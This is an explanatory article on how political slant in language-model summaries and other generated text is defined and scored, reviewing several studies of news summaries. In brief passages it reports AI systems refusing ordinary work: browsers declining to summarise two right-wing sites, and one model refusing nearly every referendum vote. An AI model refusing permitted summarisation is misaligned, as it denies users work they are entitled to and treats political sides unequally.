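# Ideological slant in summaries, stories and persuasive text written by language models

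## What political slant in generated text is and how it can be scored

Political slant in generated text is a consistent tendency of a language model's writing to favour one political side. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text; ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. People ask them to summarise the news, explain a tax proposal, draft an essay or invent a story, and any of these texts can present one party or cause more favourably than its rival without stating an opinion. A single summary that opens with a Republican senator's complaint is weak evidence of slant, because the same model may open its next summary with a Democrat's. Slant therefore has to be measured across many texts.

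The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a July 2025 executive order, makes "Ideological Neutrality" a condition for the language models that federal agencies buy, because the US government does not want to pay for models that sacrifice accuracy for ideology. Companies therefore want measurements of slant to show to buyers and critics. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* noted in October 2025, however, that it was not clear how a company could comply with the order.

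Most published tests concern US politics and use scales that run from Democrat to Republican. A score of zero on such a scale has no obvious meaning in a country with six large parties.

### How a model comes to write a political text

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers until it gets good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The result is a base model, which does little more than continue the text it receives. Rozado (2025) notes in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that base models tend not to follow instructions, which is why companies seldom offer them to the public. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Contractors write examples of good answers for it to learn from. People or other models then rate its answers,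 and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters prefer some political answers to others, so slant could enter through their ratings as well as through the pretraining documents.

The text also depends on the prompt, which contains the user's request and usually a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the text is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so a user who asks for the same summary ten times gets ten somewhat different summaries. This is one reason auditors, the researchers who test models from outside, collect hundreds of texts.

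In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) compared news articles written by language models with articles by human journalists. Models that had gone through instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, showed a consistent slant, while base models behaved quite differently.

Writing an article is an example of open-ended generation, in which the model produces free text. Much of the research has used a simpler task, asking the model direct questions about its own opinion, vote or recommendation. These are usually forced-choice questions, where the model must pick from fixed options. The most popular test is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis and a social one. It appeals to researchers because scoring the answers takes no judgement and almost no time.

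*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave that test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 set-ups that varied the language, instructions, answer format and order of the options, among other things. Most models came out libertarian-left on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the result considerably, so running the test once shows only one of the scores a model can get.

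Switching from one reasonable forced-choice test to another can change a model's measured politics even more than changing the wording. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Agreement was highest with the left-wing parties and fell towards the right, as earlier studies suggest it would. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or a no. One of the nine refused almost every time. On the questionnaire, the other eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Grok voted yes on only three of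 the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate, which looks more like resistance to change than a left-wing or right-wing position. Eight models is a small sample, and Barmettler warns that part of the gap comes from moving from a four-point scale to yes or no.

Neither instrument measures the text most users receive. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) observes that many real uses of models produce headlines and summaries, in which emphasis or tone can shift while every fact stays correct. Even if a model declines to give an opinion on gun control, its summary of a gun bill must still put some point first. Default text is what a model writes when the request names no political side, and steered text is what it writes when the user tells it to favour one. A lean in steered text only shows that the model followed the instruction, so the interesting question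 is whether it serves both sides equally well.

### Stance, selection, framing and tone

Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested eleven openly available models on issues such as reproductive rights and climate change. They made an early and still useful distinction by scoring what the texts said separately from their style, by which they meant how positive or negative the wording was.

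Political slant can involve stance, selection of facts, framing and tone. In an article about raising the minimum wage, stance is whether the article is for, against or neutral on the increase. A closing line that urges lawmakers to pass it shows that the article is for it. Selection of facts is what the article includes and leaves out, such as when it gives an estimate of lost jobs but none of higher pay. Framing is broader and covers the choice of facts, order, emphasis and wording that makes one reading of the issue more natural than another. Two articles with identical facts can frame the increase differently if one opens with a cleaner's pay slip and the other with a café that closed. Tone is how warm or cold the language is, and it can run against stance, as when a courteous article opposes the increase throughout.

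*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) defines framing as the selection, emphasis and organisation of content. It uses headline writing as its main test because framing matters more in short texts. A headline has room for perhaps ten words, so its writer has to leave out nearly everything, and many readers never read past it.

Companies categorize political bias differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists five kinds. One, the model presenting political opinions as its own, concerns stance, and another, asymmetric coverage, concerns selection. A third, "user escalation", is language that mirrors and amplifies the user's politics. It fits none of the categories above because it depends on the user and can go in either direction. A model that amplified the views of conservative and progressive users equally could have no overall slant and still score badly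 on user escalation.

### Five ways to score a text

Nearly every method follows the same arithmetic. An auditor collects $n$ texts $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from a model, gives each a score $s(y_i)$, subtracts a neutral baseline $b_i$, and takes the average:

$$\text{slant} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(y_i) - b_i\big)$$

In the examples, negative numbers mean left and positive numbers mean right. The auditor measures slant from a neutral baseline, $b$. Papers tend to describe $s$ at length but give $b$ a sentence at most.

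**Stance labels.** A reader labels each text as for, against or neutral, or as left, centre or right. The reader is now often a model judge, a language model that scores other models' texts. Rozado used a small OpenAI model to label policy recommendations this way and to score the sentiment of other texts towards 290 public figures as −1, 0 or +1. The result is the share of texts under each label, or an average score. The zero point depends on how the judge applies "neutral" or "centrist".

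Some auditors write down what they count as neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gave judges a definition modelled on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" rule and asked for ratings on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against a subject to strongly biased in its favour. *NewsBench* (2026) uses editorial rules written by experts, with worked examples and separate standards for factual, loaded and open-ended requests. The most its neutrality test can find is "approximate neutrality", on the grounds that no set of rules fully settles the concept. A separate test of political lean sorts answers into left, right and no clear lean. A high share of answers with no clear lean is weak evidence of neutrality, because that group includes texts whose signals conflict, that lean in ways the rules do not cover, or that are too subtle to classify.

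The main weakness of using a model as a judge is that the judge may be slanted too. Trhlik and Stenetorp found political slant in models even when the models were classifying other texts. A judge that shares the slant of the model that wrote a text will tend to label the text as centrist, and collecting more texts does not help, because the same error affects all of them. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall raises this objection to the tests published by OpenAI and Anthropic, which use the companies' own models as graders. In a robustness check in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, 95.8% of ratings did not flip between positive and negative, which suggests that there was little random noise, but a slanted judge can also give consistent ratings.

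**Closeness to partisan language.** This method needs no judge. It goes back to a 2010 study of US newspapers by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, and it relies on the fact that politicians choose their words. Republicans in Congress prefer "death tax" for what Democrats call the "estate tax", because, as Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, recount, "death tax" sounds as if it hits everyone. Rozado compiled 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party from speeches in Congress, had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on politicians, and compared how often the phrases turned up. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two lists of phrase frequencies $P$ and $Q$, with $M$ as their average, it is

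$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ use every phrase in the same proportion, and it grows as the proportions become more different. The slant score is the model's divergence from Democratic speech minus its divergence from Republican speech. A negative score means the model's language is closer to Democratic speech, and a score of zero means it is equally far from both.

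Counting partisan phrases can measure the slant of a newspaper's yearly output, but it reveals almost nothing about the slant of a single paragraph. Across a million news articles from 48 outlets, Rozado found a correlation of 0.80 between an outlet's use of partisan phrases and its rating by AllSides, a company that classifies news media as left, centre or right. Wang and colleagues used a similar score on 6.9 million Reddit posts and comments, most of them presumably written by people, and compared it with seven trained classifiers of political leaning. None of the classifiers explained more than about 0.1% of the variation in the score. Wang and colleagues take the correlations as support because all are positive and statistically significant, but with nearly seven million observations almost any correlation would be statistically significant. It is more likely that the comments are too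 short for the method. They average 34 words, and at least half of all the posts and comments score zero, which may just mean that they contain none of the listed phrases.

It is also unclear whether a score of zero is politically neutral. Rozado notes that phrases typical of Democrats, such as "health insurance" or "domestic violence", may just be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" or "marine corps". If so, a model that writes ordinary English would score slightly left for no political reason. An experimental model that Rozado trained on right-wing material leaned only slightly towards Republican phrases, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

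When a model summarises or rewrites a text, the original can serve as the baseline. The auditor scores both texts in the same way and subtracts the original's score from the model's, so zero means the model added no slant. A faithful summary of a slanted article scores zero, so this method measures the slant the model adds but not the total slant the reader sees.

A summary's slant can also be measured against texts other than its source article. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four families of models for neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports from centrist outlets, and measured how similar each summary was to left-wing and to right-wing coverage of the same event. A summary counted as neutral if it was equally similar to both. A separate program converted each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and similarity was the cosine of the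 angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Gemini's summaries were closer to both sides than the other models' were, presumably more because of thoroughness than politics, so only the gap between the two similarities bears on slant. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) uses a polarization index to compare a model's default summaries with its own steered ones.

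**Symmetry between paired prompts.** Paired prompts are two requests that differ only in the political side they serve. The auditor compares the two answers for length, helpfulness, warmth or refusals, and scores the difference. For example, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores the consistency of sentiment and of helpfulness on pairs such as Obama and Reagan. This method defines neutrality as equal treatment, so nobody has to say where the political centre is. However, it assumes that the two subjects are equivalent. Obama and Reagan had different records, so two accurate texts about them would be expected to differ somewhat.

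**Human ratings.** The last method is to have people rate the text. *AI's Political Architecture* describes putting contentious political questions to each model, asking a representative sample of Americans whether the answers are slanted and in which direction, and averaging their ratings. Zero is the point where the perceived left and right slants cancel out. That point depends on who the raters are, and Republicans in the sample saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did. The essay also found that grades given by models acting as judges frequently diverge from the public's.

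Ratings are also limited because readers may not distinguish between the qualities an auditor wants to measure separately. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins equal approval from opposing sides. Participants rated answers on approval, bias, fairness, how well they summed up the issue and whether they included the participant's own view. The five ratings correlated strongly. Stray and colleagues took this as a sign that they had captured something stable, which seems reasonable, but it also means that an auditor can't tell from a low fairness rating whether the answer left out a fact or used an unsympathetic adjective.

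### Two summaries of one bill

The example below, in which the bill, figures and scores are all invented, shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Suppose a bill would raise the federal tax on large inheritances and spend the money on schools. Most progressives support it and most conservatives oppose it. A model writes two summaries of the bill.

Summary A: "The bill would pay for repairs at 2,000 schools. The money would come from raising the death tax, which about 4,000 estates owe each year, from 40 to 45 percent. A farm group warns that some heirs would have to sell land."

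Summary B: "Some heirs would have to sell land under the bill, a farm group warns. The bill would raise the estate tax, which about 4,000 estates owe each year, from 40 to 45 percent. The money would pay for repairs at 2,000 schools."

A and B give the same facts, but A opens with the bill's benefits, which favours the progressive side, and B opens with its possible costs, which favours the conservative side. In each text, the name used for the tax favours the side that the order does not. The phrase-count score is the number of Republican phrases minus the number of Democratic phrases, divided by the total of both.

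| Method | What counts as zero | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance label | No argument for or against the bill | 0 | 0 |
| Partisan phrases | Equal use of both parties' phrases | +1 (right) | −1 (left) |
| Comparison with a source that opens with the tax | The order of facts in the source | Moved left | Moved right |
| Paired prompts | Equal treatment of an opposite bill | No score from one text | No score from one text |
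| Human ratings, from −1 to +1 | Readers' perceived slants cancel out | −0.3 | +0.2 |

A strict judge of stance finds no stance in either summary. The phrase count shows a strong lean in both, in the opposite direction from the one readers perceived. Readers in this story reacted to the opening sentence and hardly noticed the name of the tax. The methods are all working correctly, but they measure different features of the text, and here those features conflict.

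The source comparison could also give the same texts different scores. If the original article had appeared in a farming newspaper and opened with the land sales, B would follow its order exactly and score zero, while A would score further left than before.

The paired-prompt method requires a second bill, one that cuts the same tax and cancels the repairs. If the model's summary of that bill opens with the schools that lose their repairs, then both it and summary A put the progressive concern first, even though one bill helps that concern and the other hurts it. The pair then shows a lean that neither summary shows alone. If the second summary opens instead with the heirs who keep their land, the model has led both times with what the bill's supporters like, and the pair counts as balanced.

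### Where zero lies

Every method takes its neutral point from somewhere, whether a written rule, the midpoint between two parties, a source article, equal treatment or a sample of readers. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no such choice could be truly neutral. They argue that moderate views are political too, so a text that adopts them takes a position, and that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They also argue that nobody could verify neutrality, because an auditor cannot foresee consequences or observe intentions. They add that models learn from material that people wrote and selected, and that a model that is neutral on average can still lean in a given answer because its output is partly random.

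They list eight ways developers can still get closer to neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. In a single answer, a model can refuse, reply without answering directly, set out all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label it as such. Across all its answers, it can treat every user and topic alike or mirror each user's views, or its developer can publish its known leanings. Finally, a market can achieve balance by offering a choice of many models with different leanings.

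Some of these approximations contradict each other. A model that mirrors each user cannot also treat all users alike, so a paired-prompt test that varied the politics of the person asking would record as slant what the mirroring approach counts as neutrality. Refusals can also mislead an auditor. A model that refuses every political request gets a perfect score on stance labels but is useless, and a model that refuses one side's requests more often than the other's is biased by those refusals, as Fisher and colleagues note.

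They also tried the scheme on four models of the time. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o set out several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% and Llama 3.3 in about 8%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and a small check by human annotators found only 75% agreement, so the figures illustrate the scheme better than they rank the models.

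Fisher and colleagues note that some philosophers instead adopt neutrality of justification, which requires only that political principles not rest on the claim that one idea of the good life is superior. This may be attainable for anyone willing to accept tolerance as a starting point. But the standard applies to reasons, so it would be hard to turn into a score for a news summary.

Another objection is to the term "political bias" itself. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out that bias in statistics means the difference between an estimate and the truth. Political bias would then be a departure from neutrality, but nobody has defined neutrality well, so the term has no clear meaning. Stray and colleagues make a related complaint about questionnaire studies, which report that models miss the zero point of a test or do not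 match the spread of human opinion, though nobody has argued that either is neutral. Aldahoul and colleagues would instead measure ideology, a pattern of expressed positions, much as political scientists place legislators by their votes.

The researchers collected the votes of 1,327 members of Congress on 1,221 bills since 2007, asked 43 models to act as a member of the House and vote on the same bills, and estimated a position for every legislator and model on a common scale. Those who vote alike end up close together, and the scale has no defined neutral point. The researchers did the same with Supreme Court cases and with 46 questions from large surveys of voters. The results can place a model near a particular group of legislators or near the median voter, which is at least a claim that someone can check.

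The objection is right about the word but somewhat overstates the problem for scoring in practice. If an auditor compares two models on the same requests, with the same baseline, they can subtract one result from the other in the formula above, and $b$ drops out. The auditor can therefore meaningfully ask which model leans further left even if nobody can say where the centre is, provided that the scoring itself does not favour one of them. *AI’s Political Architecture* likewise argues that contested issues have no ground truth, but that one can still compare the relative slant of different answers. Claiming that a particular model is neutral, as the executive order requires, does need a defensible zero.

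Measurements of ideology depend on the chosen reference group. A model in the middle of the US Congress might be far from the middle of the Swiss parliament. Aldahoul and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates also depend on the role they assigned. Their test was also forced-choice, since the models could only vote yes, no or abstain. To place a news summary on the same scale, someone would first have to turn its sentences into positions, which would bring back the problems of stance labels and phrase counts.

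One of their findings still applies to free text. The models looked moderate overall largely because strongly partisan positions on particular topics averaged out, some more liberal than those of strong Democrats and others more conservative than those of strong Republicans. An average slant score can hide partisan positions in the same way. If a model's texts lean left on guns and right on crime, the mean over both can be zero, but a user who asks only about guns will still get left-leaning text.

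## Slant in news summaries

News summaries are convenient for studying slant in default text because the source article limits what the model has reason to write. In 2024 Vijay and colleagues tested for slant in summaries of news about US politics. They collected 20,344 articles through Google News, most of them from 2022 and 2023, on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Each of four models summarised every article three times, once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one, for a total of about 244,000 summaries.

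The models were LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2. The first three have only seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models would have taken too much computing power for a study of this size. All four are long out of date, so the results are now of historical interest, but the problems with the method recur in newer work.

The steered summaries contained the expected talking points. Words such as "strict" and "violence" appeared more often in pro-Democratic summaries about guns, and "security" and "fence" in pro-Republican summaries about immigration. More surprisingly, in an example published by Vijay and colleagues, the default summary of news about hoax calls reporting shootings at New Mexico schools described the events as showing an "urgent need for gun control" and recommended such policies. It matched the pro-Democratic version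 almost word for word, except that the pro-Democratic version was written as "a democrat newspaper".

However, both versions in the example capitalise "Gun Control" mid-sentence, so the model may have copied the topic name from its instructions. If it did, the default prompt had already pointed it towards gun policy.

### The polarization index

To test for slant more systematically than examples allow, Vijay and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled texts how to sort new ones. One classifier separated a model's default summaries from its pro-Democratic summaries, and another separated the default summaries from the pro-Republican ones. If the default summaries lean Democratic, the first task should be harder, because the two sets of summaries are more alike. Each test set held equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

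Let $A_D$ be the accuracy on the Democratic task and $A_R$ the accuracy on the Republican one. The polarization index is

$$P = A_D - A_R$$

A negative score means that the default summaries are closer to the Democratic ones. On average, the classifiers were right 55.45% of the time on the Democratic task and 57.99% on the Republican one, which gives $P = 55.45 - 57.99 = -2.54$ percentage points. Vijay and colleagues also calculated the index for each model and issue separately, and the mean of those scores is −2.83:

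| Issue | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −4.30 | −3.51 | −2.39 | −0.96 |
| Guns | −5.21 | −1.14 | −9.49 | +1.33 |
| Healthcare | −6.14 | −2.83 | −4.14 | +0.75 |
| Immigration | −5.66 | −2.95 | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.98 | −1.87 | −2.83 | −0.53 |
| Average | −4.86 | −2.46 | −3.95 | −0.04 |

Eighteen of the twenty scores are negative. The most extreme is PaLM 2's score on guns, but the same model scores close to zero on immigration. Vicuna averages almost exactly zero. It is a LLaMA model that researchers trained further on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so the further training may have removed most of the measured slant, although one pair of models is weak evidence for that.

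Each score is the difference between two accuracies, each measured by sorting roughly 8,000 summaries, so random error alone could move a score by about 1.5 points in either direction. Seven of the twenty scores, including all five of Vicuna's, are that close to zero. The other thirteen are all negative, so chance does not explain the overall pattern.

### Does the index measure the default text?

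Accuracies of 55% and 58% are not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that identified 11% of the summaries with certainty and guessed on the rest would be right about 55% of the time, and one that identified 16% would reach 58%. The classifiers did better in some cases, with up to 67% and 69% on abortion, but in general they could hardly tell a default summary from either of the steered ones. The models may have been bad at writing partisan summaries, or all three versions may have mostly repeated the same facts from the article. Either way, the index is a small difference between two weak signals.

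A more serious problem is that the index would also be negative if the model merely exaggerated its Republican version. For example, if the default summaries sit at 0, the centre of a partisan scale, with the pro-Democratic ones at −1 and the pro-Republican ones at +2, the classifier can more easily distinguish the Republican summaries from the default. $P$ is then negative even though the default text has no slant. To rule this out, an auditor would have to show that the two steered versions are equally partisan, or score the default text against something the model did not write.

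The classifiers could also have picked up differences that have little to do with politics. A phrase like "a democrat newspaper" immediately reveals a summary's assigned slant, and if phrases stating the slant appeared more often in a model's pro-Republican summaries than in its pro-Democratic ones, the index would fall. The classifiers may also have used length. LLaMA's default summaries averaged 155 words, its pro-Democratic ones 164 and its pro-Republican ones 169, which might make the pro-Republican ones easier to identify. But PaLM 2's index is still negative, even though its pro-Republican summaries were closer in length to its default ones than its pro-Democratic summaries were.

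Vijay and colleagues also compared the 20 words most typical of each side across models and reported an average overlap of 55% for Democratic words and 52% for Republican ones. Those averages include each model's perfect overlap with itself, and without it they fall to 40.5% and 36.7%. The words also come from steered text.

### Collapse toward the centre

Newer models have a different tendency. In the summary test in *Left, Right, or Center?*, nine models summarised 1,000 articles, drawn in equal numbers from those AllSides labels left, centre and right. Each model wrote four summaries of every article, about 100 tokens apiece: faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model judge, then labelled each summary left, centre or right.

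The judge gave a faithful summary the same label as the original article only 38% to 44% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. In most of the mismatches, across all kinds of summary, the judge labelled the text as centre. The paper treats this "center-collapse" as a general failing of the models.

For the faithful summaries, most of the collapse probably comes from the judge. In a separate test in the same paper, the models labelled 12,000 original articles, again balanced between left, centre and right. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with AllSides was 0.205 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With three balanced labels, that is an accuracy of about 47%. The judge therefore mislabelled more than half of the original articles, and its accuracy on the summaries was only 3 to 9 points lower. An auditor who looked only at the summaries would blame the models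 for removing slant that the judge had also missed in the articles.

The steered summaries are better evidence of collapse, since the models had explicit instructions to take a side. Grok 4 followed these instructions most reliably. The judge labelled 95% of its summaries as left when it was told to lean left, and 83% as right when it was told to lean right. The figures were 85% and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 52% and 32% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 12% and 7% for Qwen 3, a small open model. The judge labelled nearly all the failed attempts "centre".

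*Left, Right, or Center?* suggests that safety training makes models prefer cautious language and that Grok has weaker guardrails. That may explain the differences between the commercial models, but the paper did not test it. The small models may simply be worse at following the instruction.

Every model for which these figures are given did better with left-leaning text than with right-leaning text. If Vijay and colleagues' models had the same weakness, their pro-Republican summaries would have been milder and so closer to the default text, which would have raised the polarization index. Exaggerated Republican summaries therefore seem a less likely explanation for the negative scores. But the comparison is across different models and scorers, and a judge that is worse at recognising right-wing language would produce the same gap.

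### How browsers change slanted articles

Most people who ask for a summary press a button rather than write a careful prompt. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. A script opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right, and saved each browser's summary. GPT-5.2 then rated articles and summaries on the same scale, from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), so each article served as the neutral baseline for its summary.

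Averaged over the three browsers, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning articles got a summary that was less slanted than the article. Of the articles with no lean, 95% got a summary with no lean. The browsers reduce political bias on this measure, but most slanted articles still got a summary that was at least as slanted.

The browsers also differed. The last column below shows the average rating of the summaries minus the average rating of the articles, using the slant formula from the previous section and the label counts that Xia and colleagues published. A negative number means the summaries were to the left of the articles.

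| Browser | Left-leaning articles made more neutral | Right-leaning articles made more neutral | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 34% | 53% | −0.044 |
| Chrome | 30% | 28% | +0.011 |
| Comet | 21% | 19% | +0.015 |

Edge is the outlier, but even its shift is small on a scale from −2 to +2. The other two browsers moved the articles towards zero, which was a very slight shift to the right because the articles as a whole leaned very slightly to the left.

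The judge also rated how favourable each text was to each party. Xia and colleagues found an asymmetry in all three browsers: 41% of pro-Republican articles got a more neutral summary, but only 23% of anti-Republican ones did. For Democrats the two rates were nearly equal, at 35% and 33%. To explain this apparent bias against Republicans, the researchers read 20 articles and their summaries. They found that praise often consisted of positive framing and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily drops. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so it stayed in the summary. Criticism of Democrats was also more often a side theme in articles that mainly praised Republicans, which made it easier to leave out. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on only 20 articles.

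The asymmetry also affects the overall balance less than it might seem from the percentages. There were five times as many anti-Republican articles as pro-Republican ones, so a smaller percentage of them is still more articles. In the original articles, the share that were positive about a party minus the share that were negative was 14.4 points lower for Republicans than for Democrats. In the summaries, this gap was 15.2 points in Edge, 13.8 in Comet and 12.8 in Chrome. Someone who read all the summaries would have seen roughly the same balance as someone who read all the articles, although a reader who mostly follows pro-Republican news would notice the softening more.

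Edge may still have a real bias. For example, Comet reported that an article argued it was misleading to blame Donald Trump for something, while Edge wrote that the article discussed whether Trump was responsible. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear, concise", but it sometimes replaces "concise" with "neutral". It did this in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of its summaries of pro-Democratic ones. Edge seems to treat praise of Republicans as needing correction more often than praise of Democrats.

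The direction of change also depended on the topic. On immigration, 36% of right-leaning articles moved towards neutral, but only 16% of left-leaning ones did. Articles on gender and diversity with no lean got left-leaning summaries 14% of the time and right-leaning ones 3% of the time. On guns the pattern reversed, with 36% of left-leaning articles moving to neutral compared with 28% of right-leaning ones. Vijay and colleagues had measured the strongest Democratic lean on guns.

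The outlet's name may also have influenced the summary. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got right-leaning summaries and only 1% got left-leaning ones. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6% got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones. Right-leaning articles became neutral in 62% of cases when they appeared in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% in centrist ones. The browsers may instead have picked up something in the articles that the judge missed, so testing the same text under two different outlet names would be worthwhile.

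Two features of the study probably make the browsers look better than they are. A summary is much shorter than its article, so it has fewer phrases that a judge could mark as slanted. Also, some articles got a slanted rating by mistake, and their summaries would tend to get a neutral rating, which counts as a reduction in slant. In a check on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on ideology 80% of the time, so such mistakes must be fairly common.

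The sample also leaves out Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two right-wing sites, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Refusing to summarise one side's outlets is itself unequal treatment, and a test that leaves those outlets out does not measure it.

### Models that lean in different directions

A model that combines several articles into one summary must divide the space among them. For *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) built a collection of 742 articles on 181 news events, each covered by left, centre and right outlets. They tested 13 open models from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. In one test, the models received equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, and a classifier labelled the political lean of the summaries. By this measure, a fair summary is one third left, one third centre and one third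 right.

Only 4% to 22% of each model's content was centrist. Most models leaned right, and size had no consistent effect. The largest Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, was the most right-leaning model, with 66% right-leaning content and 25% left-leaning, while the smallest Gemma was one of the most balanced in the test. The smallest Qwen leaned left, with 54% left-leaning content and 39% right-leaning, but the largest Qwen had 51% right-leaning content and 27% left-leaning. The Llama models had between 50% and 56% right-leaning content.

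These results seem to contradict both the Democratic lean in the 2024 study and the collapse toward the centre. But Huang and colleagues took one third of each as the expected result and did not check this against the classifier's labels for the source articles. If the classifier seldom labels anything as centrist, even a faithful summary would appear to have lost the centre. The comparison between models is safer because the same classifier scored all 13 on the same articles. The gap between Gemma's 66% and the smallest Qwen's 39% is hard to explain by a scoring fault alone. A shared leftward lean in summaries therefore seems unlikely, at least among open models of this generation.

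*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* found much smaller differences when it compared models' summaries with left-wing and right-wing coverage. Most of the summaries that Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini wrote of the 1,018 centrist reports were about equally similar to the left-wing and right-wing articles. Gemini's summaries were slightly further right than those of the other three models, which did not differ significantly from each other. The largest gap, between Gemini and GPT, was 0.005 on the cosine similarity scale, or 0.14 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, Gemini's summary would be further right than GPT's for about 55% of events, a difference too small for readers to notice.

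The study's design partly explains the near-zero result. The sources were centrist reports, the models were prompted to use "a neutral and objective tone", and similarity between text vectors depends heavily on topic and only slightly on politics. The paper also contradicts itself within one paragraph about whether the summaries most similar to the coverage are closer to the left or the right, so that finding is best ignored.

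Evidence from outside the US is scarce. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) measured how faithfully summaries of European Parliament debates reflected each speech. Fidelity followed a U-shaped pattern over the course of the debate. A statistical model that corrected for this showed that fidelity could also depend on the speaker's party group, and that the choice of summarisation method could affect it. The party effect was not measurable before the correction. If a party tends to speak at a particular point in debates, a model can underrepresent it just by neglecting that part of the text. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that putting the left, centre or right article first had no significant effect in any of 195 statistical tests.

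### Why the results disagree

The studies probably differ most in their mix of sources. Vijay and colleagues used whatever Google News returned on five divisive issues. If more of those articles came from the left, faithful summaries would also lean left, and the lean would be wrongly attributed to the model because the polarization index is calculated without the source articles. The browser study avoids this problem by subtracting the source's score. Its articles were also milder, since they covered all of politics and 61% had no lean. The embedding study started from centrist reports, which had little slant to carry over or remove.

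The measures also define zero differently. On the polarization index, zero is the point equally far from the model's own two caricatures, while in the browser study it is the article. The same summaries from a single model could therefore lean Democratic on the index, move towards the centre in the browser test and lean right by the one-third rule, without contradiction.

The studies also differ in the age of their models. The 2024 study used small models from the first wave after ChatGPT, while Xia and colleagues collected their summaries in February and March 2026 from commercial products whose makers had faced complaints about political bias for years. The results are consistent with the companies having fixed the problem, but nobody has run the old and new models on the same articles with the same scorer. The models in *When Bigger Isn't Better* are not the newest either, and they are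 far smaller than the ones behind browser summary buttons.

The studies' scoring methods differ as much as the models they tested. Two studies used large model judges, from Google and OpenAI, that could recognise an argument, while the others used classifiers or text vectors that mostly respond to vocabulary. A useful next step would be to run all of the scorers on the same set of articles and summaries. Until someone does, the browser study deserves the most weight as evidence of what users get, because it compared summaries from real products with the source articles and checked its judge against human judgments. It gives little reason to think that today's summary buttons systematically push US news to the left, except perhaps in Edge and on a few topics.

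### Whether the centre is the right place for a summary

These findings don't settle whether a model should move a partisan article towards the centre. If a user asks for a summary of an opinion column that attacks a tax cut, and the summary says that the column "examines" the tax cut, the summary is neutral in tone but misleads the user about the column. Accuracy checks can miss this. Xia and colleagues had a model check every sentence of the summaries against the article, and 83% of sentences passed, but a summary can leave out the article's argument even when each sentence is true.

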